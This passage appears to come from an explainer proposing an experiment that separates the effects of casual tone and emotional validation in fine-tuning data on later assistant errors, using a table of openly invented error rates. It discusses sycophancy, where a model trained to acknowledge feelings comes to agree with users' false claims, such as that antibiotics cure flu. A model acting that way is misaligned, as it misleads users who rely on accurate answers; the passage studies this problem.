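A new experiment could rewrite the same conversations in four ways, varying familiarity and validation separately. Suppose a user writes, "I've been so low since the split, and now I've got flu. How long does it last?" The error rates in this table are invented:

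| Version | Training answer | Errors on later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, no validation | "Influenza usually lasts about a week." | 20% |
| Distant, with validation | "It is understandable to feel low after a separation. Influenza usually lasts about a week." | 27% |
| Familiar, no validation | "Flu's usually about a week, mate." | 21% |
| Familiar, with validation | "Course you're low after a split, mate. Flu's usually about a week." | 28% |

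The two familiar versions average 24.5 and the two distant ones average 23.5, so the effect of familiarity is 1 point. The effect of validation, calculated the same way, is 27.5 − 20.5, or 7 points. With these results, a developer could keep the casual style and look more closely at how the assistant responds to feelings. If the two effects were reversed, a formal assistant could safely be sympathetic.

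The experiment would also need a fifth model, trained on the unchanged answers, to measure the damage from fine-tuning alone. The answers should be similar in length, and the models should be larger and newer than the ones Shi and colleagues used. The tests should run over several messages and include sad users and false beliefs, with separate scores for acknowledging a feeling and agreeing with a claim.

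The validating training answers in the table only accept that the user feels low, and none of the training answers endorses a false belief. If models trained on the validating answers still became more likely to agree that antibiotics cure flu, they would have generalised from accepting people's feelings to accepting their factual claims. Developers would then need to train them explicitly to accept feelings without agreeing with false claims.
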